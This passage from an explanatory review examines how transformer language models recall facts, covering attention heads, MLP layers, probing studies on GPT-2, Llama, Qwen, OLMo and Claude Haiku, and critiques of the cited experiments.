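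The errors of models that are too small also suggest how they store facts. A model with 48 dimensions got 59 per cent of the answers right, and 84 per cent of its errors were answers to a different question about the same subject. With real people, such an error would be giving Chopin's place of death when asked where he was born. In a frozen model with similar accuracy, only 39 per cent of the errors were of this kind. The half-trained head in the experiment by Nichani and colleagues instead gave another subject's answer to the right question. Errors about the right subject may therefore indicate that the facts are stored together in the subject's vector and the model has failed to select the right one.

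Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a small one-layer model on about 184,000 sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, and it learned nearly all of them. Linear probes given only the embeddings of a subject's tokens predicted the first word of the answer 71 per cent of the time for subjects they had not seen. Accuracy fell to 52 per cent after the transformer layer. The model's attention head therefore received vectors that already contained many of the answers.

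In five full-size language models, the embeddings contained less of this information and the middle and upper layers contained more. On a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first, the probes for facts about people averaged 0.44 on the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. These results fit the enrichment that Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2 and GPT-J. They are weaker evidence than the experiments with invented facts, because the researchers only probed these models and did not replace their facts to see which weights still worked.

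## Evidence from other models and from the course of training

Most of the evidence from full-size models so far comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, which are several years old and differ from newer models in design and training data. Even within the GPT-2 family, one group of researchers found a different division of labour between the heads and the MLP layers.

### Heads that pass on the country's name

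Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, worked mainly with the smallest GPT-2 model. They combined 15 countries with 15 prompt wordings, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", and projected the vector at the last position onto the vocabulary after each layer. The country's name became prominent at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10.

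They compare this to calling a function in a computer program. Heads pass the argument, "France", to the last position, and a later MLP layer applies the function "get the capital" to it.

To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's output with its average over all the prompts, which removes information about the particular country. They let this change affect the final vector directly but not through later layers. L9H8 and L10H0 contributed most to the right answer. Both attend mainly to the country, and the more they attend to it, the more their output points towards the country's own name (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90). On this account, the heads carry the subject to the end of the prompt and don't recall facts about it.

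However, L9H8 also does part of the second job. When Lv and colleagues applied its OV matrix to the country's vector from the running model, correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens. Some still appeared when the researchers used only the country's embedding. L9H8 was inactive when the prompts asked which company developed a product, so it seems to specialise in countries, like the capital heads that Elhelo and Geva found in larger models. L10H0 was active in both tasks, and its OV matrix does not turn countries into capitals.

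Two familiar heads, L10H7 and L11H10, worked against the answer. They mainly lowered the score of the country's name, as we would expect from heads that suppress copying.

### What the MLP layer adds

The capital overtakes the country only after MLP layer 10 has added its output. But that output, projected onto the vocabulary, gives almost no probability to either word. To explain this, Lv and colleagues approximated the output of each MLP layer as

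m = b + Σ_h w_h a_h + w_r r

where a_h is the output of head h in the same layer, r is the vector that entered the layer, and each w is a single number. The vector b is the same for every prompt.

They then looked only at the plane that contains the output vectors of the country and the capital. In this plane, the direction of b was close to the direction from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946. They concluded that b performs the function.

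A constant vector doesn't vary with the country in the prompt, though, so it adds the same amount to the score for "Paris" whether the question is about France or Italy. The following invented scores, which ignore the final normalisation, show the effect it could have when the question is about France.

| Token | Before the MLP layer | Constant adds | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 10 | −1 | 9 |
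| "Paris" | 9 | +1 | 10 |
| "Italy" | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| "Rome" | 5 | +1 | 6 |

The constant puts capitals ahead of countries, but "Paris" beats "Rome" only because it was already 4 points ahead. Something else must have linked France to Paris. It could be L9H8, whose matrix writes capitals, or the vectors for "France" and "Paris" could be similar. Consistent with this, the vector at the last position before MLP layer 10 was already almost as similar to the capital (cosine similarity 0.197) as to the country (0.213).

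The MLP layer may still contribute something specific to each country that the approximation misses. Lv and colleagues put the error for layer 10 at about 1 per cent, but they seem to have divided the typical error in one coordinate by the length of the whole 768-dimensional vector. If so, the error is about 27 per cent of that length, which is large enough that it could include a lookup for each country.

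Larger models showed similar steps, with some exceptions. In Llama-2-7B, the constants in layers 19 and 22 also pointed from country to capital, with similarities of 0.88 and 0.77. In OPT-1.3B, on a prompt about England, the constant in layer 20 pointed from "England" towards "not" instead of "London". The developer task in the small GPT-2 doesn't fit the sequence well either, because the developer's name emerged at layer 8, before L10H0 could have passed on the name of the product.

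### When both accounts can be true

Geva and colleagues found extraction events in the attention layers of a larger GPT-2. This need not conflict with Lv and colleagues' finding that the capital overtakes the country only after an MLP layer. An extraction event depends on what one attention layer adds, whereas they tracked the running total. The heads in a layer could add more to "Paris" than to any other token while "France" still has the higher total.

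Different facts may also take different routes, since Geva and colleagues found extraction events in MLP layers too.

The accounts would conflict on a prompt where, under one, a head extracts "Paris" and, under the other, the heads supply only the name "France" and an MLP layer supplies "Paris". One test would be to delete the part of L9H8's output that points towards the capital and check whether the model still answers correctly. If it does, either later layers can find the capital from the country's name or another head has supplied it.

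Fierro and colleagues moved vectors between prompts, but their experiment can't show whether a vector already contains the answer. If a moved vector makes the model answer "Paris" to a question about Germany, the vector may contain "Paris", or it may contain "France" and "capital", which a later MLP layer combines.

The order of words in the prompt also matters. In "the capital of France is", the relation comes first, so the vector at "France" can already contain information about capitals. Lv and colleagues also tried "France's capital is", where the vector at "France" can't contain this information because the relation comes later. The same two heads remained important, but the probability of the country's name at layer 9 fell from as much as 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. The country's name therefore stands out much less at this stage when the subject comes first, as it does in most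 of the prompts that Geva and colleagues used.

The small GPT-2 gave the capital an average probability of only 5.53 per cent and often ranked a safe continuation such as "not" above it. Geva and colleagues kept only prompts for which the answer was the model's top prediction.

### Early attention in Qwen models

Choe and colleagues compared how 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families build up the subject's vector, an earlier stage of recall. They used facts from CounterFact that the models recalled correctly. The DeepSeek models were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained further, so the comparison covers only three designs.

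The first experiment, causal tracing, added noise to the subject and restored either attention or MLP outputs at its last token. In GPT-2 and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers usually helped most. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention layers also helped a lot.

The second experiment restored the subject's vector but kept either the attention output or the MLP output noisy. If a layer matters, keeping it noisy should undo much of the benefit of restoring the vector. The table shows how much of the benefit disappeared when the researchers did this in the layers where each component's effect had been most concentrated.

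| Model | Attention kept noisy | MLP kept noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

This appears to contradict the first experiment, because attention mattered least in the two models where restoring it had seemed so useful. Choe and colleagues argue that information can bypass a damaged attention layer. They therefore rely more on their third experiment, in which they cancelled the updates from five layers at a time. In most Qwen models, cancelling the early attention updates removed many related words from the subject's vector.

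Another explanation fits all three results. Early attention may give the MLP layers a clear representation of the subject's identity, and the MLP layers may then supply the facts. Restoring the attention output would help a damaged model because it restores that identity. Once the rest of the vector is clean, the attention output would matter less, but the MLP layers would still be necessary. Removing five attention layers would leave the MLP layers with too little information about the subject.

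The simplest version of this explanation, that early heads join the pieces of a name, can't account for the whole difference between the Qwen and GPT models. Choe and colleagues tested 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens, and early attention still mattered more in the Qwen models. Even then, a head can attend to its own position and pass on the subject's identity in a form that the MLP layers can use.

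So the finding doesn't show that Qwen's early heads store facts. It also concerns an earlier step than the extraction that Geva and colleagues described, since the early heads help prepare the subject's vector, which the extraction heads read much later. A model could rely on early attention to prepare the vector and still use late heads to extract the fact.

The results also do not always follow model family. Like the Qwen models, Llama-3.2-3B lost many related words when the researchers removed early attention, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. The researchers compared the size of the MLP layers, the number of heads and the vocabulary, but none of these explained the pattern.

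Grouped-query attention did not explain the difference either. In this design, several heads share one set of key and value projections but keep their own output projections, so their OV matrices differ only in the output projection. Both the Llama and Qwen models use grouped-query attention, yet most of the Llama models behaved like GPT-2.

Choe and colleagues recommend that people who edit facts in Qwen models focus more on the attention layers. That seems premature, since Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was a poor guide to where edits work.

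### Relation information in the heads' outputs

Newer models seem to have heads whose outputs at the end of the prompt contain a lot of information about the relation. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested this in four instruction-tuned models, three Llama and one Qwen. They trained linear probes on the heads' outputs just before the model names the second entity in a sentence.

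In one prompt, the model first saw a sentence about the actor Jackie Shroff and his family with two names left blank, and then had to write it out in full. When it reached the second blank, it had already seen the words on both sides of that blank. The sentences came from FewRel, a dataset of sentences labelled with the relation they express. The probe had to choose the right relation from five possibilities, such as "child" or "crosses" (for a bridge and a river), after training on five examples of each.

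The table shows the probe's accuracy on several inputs, where guessing would give 20 per cent. One input was the full attention state, which combines the heads' contributions. Another kept each head's output separate, and a third kept only the part of each head's output that came from the last token of the first entity.

| Input to the probe | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
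|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention state | 83.7% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 75.1% |
| Separate heads, all tokens | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 89.7% |
| Separate heads, first entity only | 65.0% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| Heads added together, first entity only | 59.6% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 59.6% |

Keeping the heads separate made the relation easier to read, which suggests that different heads specialise in different relations. But this advantage depended on enough examples. With only one example per relation, the probe for Llama-3.2 1B scored 38.9 per cent with separate heads and 59.9 per cent with the full attention state. The researchers selected 3,000 numbers per relation from a much larger set, and a single example gives little basis for choosing them.

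In the sentences with blanks, unlike in "The Colosseum is in the country of", the model had already seen the relation before it wrote the first entity's name, so that name's vector could contain the relation. The probe still did much worse with this token alone, so most of the useful information must have come from elsewhere, as it does for relation heads in Pythia.

Popovič and Färber then made the task harder by using all 16 relations at once. They scored the probes with F1, which combines how often the probe is right when it predicts a relation with the share of that relation's examples it finds. Average F1 ranged from 66.8 to 72.1 per cent across the models. In Llama-3.1 8B, F1 was 99.2 per cent for the constellation a star belongs to, but only 39.8 per cent for "part of" and 40.7 per cent for "spouse".

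Four things went with higher precision:

- The relation had fewer possible answers. Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists 88 different answers for "constellation" and 576,931 for "part of".
- Fewer other relations connected the same two entities.
- The example sentences for the relation used similar words.
- The probe relied on fewer heads.

These factors are hard to separate with only 16 relations. For example, mother, child and spouse all have many possible answers but are also easy to confuse with one another.

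The researchers checked whether the probes relied mainly on words typical of a relation, such as "bridge" for "crosses". They split each prediction by head and by token, much as Chughtai and colleagues split the score of an answer. Tokens that contributed strongly to the prediction were only slightly more likely to be such words. By a conservative measure, reliance on these words could explain 5 to 8 per cent of the errors.

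These probes identify the relation rather than the answer, so they could recognise "child" even if the model named the wrong child. The split also shows what the probe uses, which may differ from what the model uses. The experiment therefore shows that heads in newer models carry information about the relation, but it does not show that they recall the fact.

### False answers that use the same route

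If heads write facts about a subject regardless of the question, they should sometimes help produce a false answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studies such errors in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. In its example, a model outputs Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. He was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears with Chicago in text.

Each model received 12,293 prompts based on facts from Wikidata. Llama answered 3,506 correctly. The errors were sorted by blocking attention to the subject and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, the error was called an associated hallucination, meaning it relied on something the model had learned about the subject. Llama made 1,406 of these errors and 7,381 others.

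They then summed what all the heads in each layer wrote from the subject's tokens to the last position and measured the length of the resulting vector. This calculation includes the value and output projections as well as the attention weights. In Llama's middle layers, the vectors were long for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, and shorter for the other errors.

This is partly a result of how the researchers sorted the errors, as they acknowledge. They classed a hallucination as associated only if blocking attention to the subject had a larger effect than it did for the average correct answer, so we would expect a strong flow from the subject.

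Other measurements depend less on this choice. The subject's own vectors were about as long for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but up to 5 per cent shorter for other errors. Noise in those vectors also affected associated hallucinations and correct answers more than other errors. A detector trained on the attention weights from the last token to the subject scored 0.92 at telling correct answers from errors that did not rely on the subject, but only 0.58 at telling correct answers from associated hallucinations. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

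The additive account that Chughtai and colleagues gave for Pythia could explain this. Subject heads could raise the score of "Chicago" because it is connected with Obama, while relation heads raise it because it is a city. Both kinds of head would also raise the score of "Honolulu", but the model would make a mistake if they raised "Chicago" more. Cheang and colleagues did not show that the heads write "Chicago", though, because you can't tell from a vector's length which word it promotes. The heads could instead pass on Obama's identity, and a later layer could then choose the wrong city.

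### How heads change during training

All these experiments used models that had finished training. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) examines OLMo-7B at 40 points during training and again at the end. The model's developers saved copies of it as it trained, so researchers can test each copy on the same factual questions.

The questions covered ten relations. The model reached 80 per cent accuracy on locations after about 104 billion tokens of training text, and on people's names after about 293 billion. The right name was often among its top ten predictions before it became the top one.

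The researchers traced the largest contributions to each predicted token back through the network, then grouped the heads by the tokens whose traces they appeared in. General heads appeared for many tokens throughout the sentence. In this study, relation heads appeared mainly for the answers to one kind of question, and answer-specific heads for the answers to individual facts.

| Heads in OLMo-7B | First copy | Final model |
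|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The final row also includes a small group of heads that appeared mainly for subjects and answers. Even in the final model, 59 per cent of the 1,024 heads were inactive in these traces.

The general heads stayed fairly consistent during training, but the answer-specific heads kept changing. Between the last checkpoint before the final model and the final model itself, the overlap in answer-specific heads was only 0.2, measured as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either. Two groups of 99 heads with this overlap would share 33.

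The figure is less dramatic than it sounds because more than two thirds of the training took place after the last copy, which had seen 838 billion tokens compared with about 2.7 trillion for the final model. The definition also makes this group unstable. A head counts as answer-specific if it appears for at least one fact but no more than about a tenth of the facts in any relation. Since each relation has only 12 to 20 facts, many of these heads may appear for just one or two, and a small change in one trace could add or remove them.

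Still, the model kept answering most of the questions correctly while these heads changed. If each head held its own facts, we might expect the model to lose those facts or move them to other components. A simpler explanation is that the heads were reading facts stored elsewhere, although several heads could also hold copies of the same fact.

Hakimi and colleagues also report that the MLP layers were more stable than the heads. This fits the view that MLP layers store facts and heads select them, but the comparison may not be fair. OLMo has 32 MLP layers and 1,024 heads, and an MLP layer is much larger than a head, so a layer could keep appearing in the traces while the neurons inside it changed completely.

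### What heads do outside the test

The name researchers give a head depends on the text they use to study it. Chughtai and colleagues called one of Pythia's heads a subject head because of how it behaved on a small set of factual prompts, but ordinary text contains far more than factual questions.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for studying heads on ordinary text and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a head that helps the model track line length. On a wider range of text, the same head also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". These three behaviours seem unrelated.

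Another head had seemed to select the right answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues think it has a more general role, finding something in the earlier text that the model is about to mention again. In the examples they examined, its OV matrix always copied what the head attended to. The differences between tasks were in the query and key projections, which determine where the head attends.

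Researchers found the same division in a head that helps with rhymes. It can attend from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the two words share a vowel sound. Its OV matrix then just copies the line break. A head can therefore appear to store knowledge about rhyme even though its value and output projections only carry information.

A third head seems to use geographical knowledge to select which tokens to attend to. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, though one was not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The vectors of countries and their own cities tended to point in similar directions before the head's query and key projections, but pointed in opposite directions afterwards. The head seems to use a link between city and country that earlier layers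 or the embeddings had provided.

These case studies show that a label may describe only a small part of what a head does. They don't show that the labels for Pythia's heads are wrong, because none of them is about recalling a fact at the end of a prompt. The geographical head was also hard to understand from the words it attended to. In a passage about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", because an earlier head had written information about Zambia there. Pythia-6.9b may do something similar when it recalls a player's sport.
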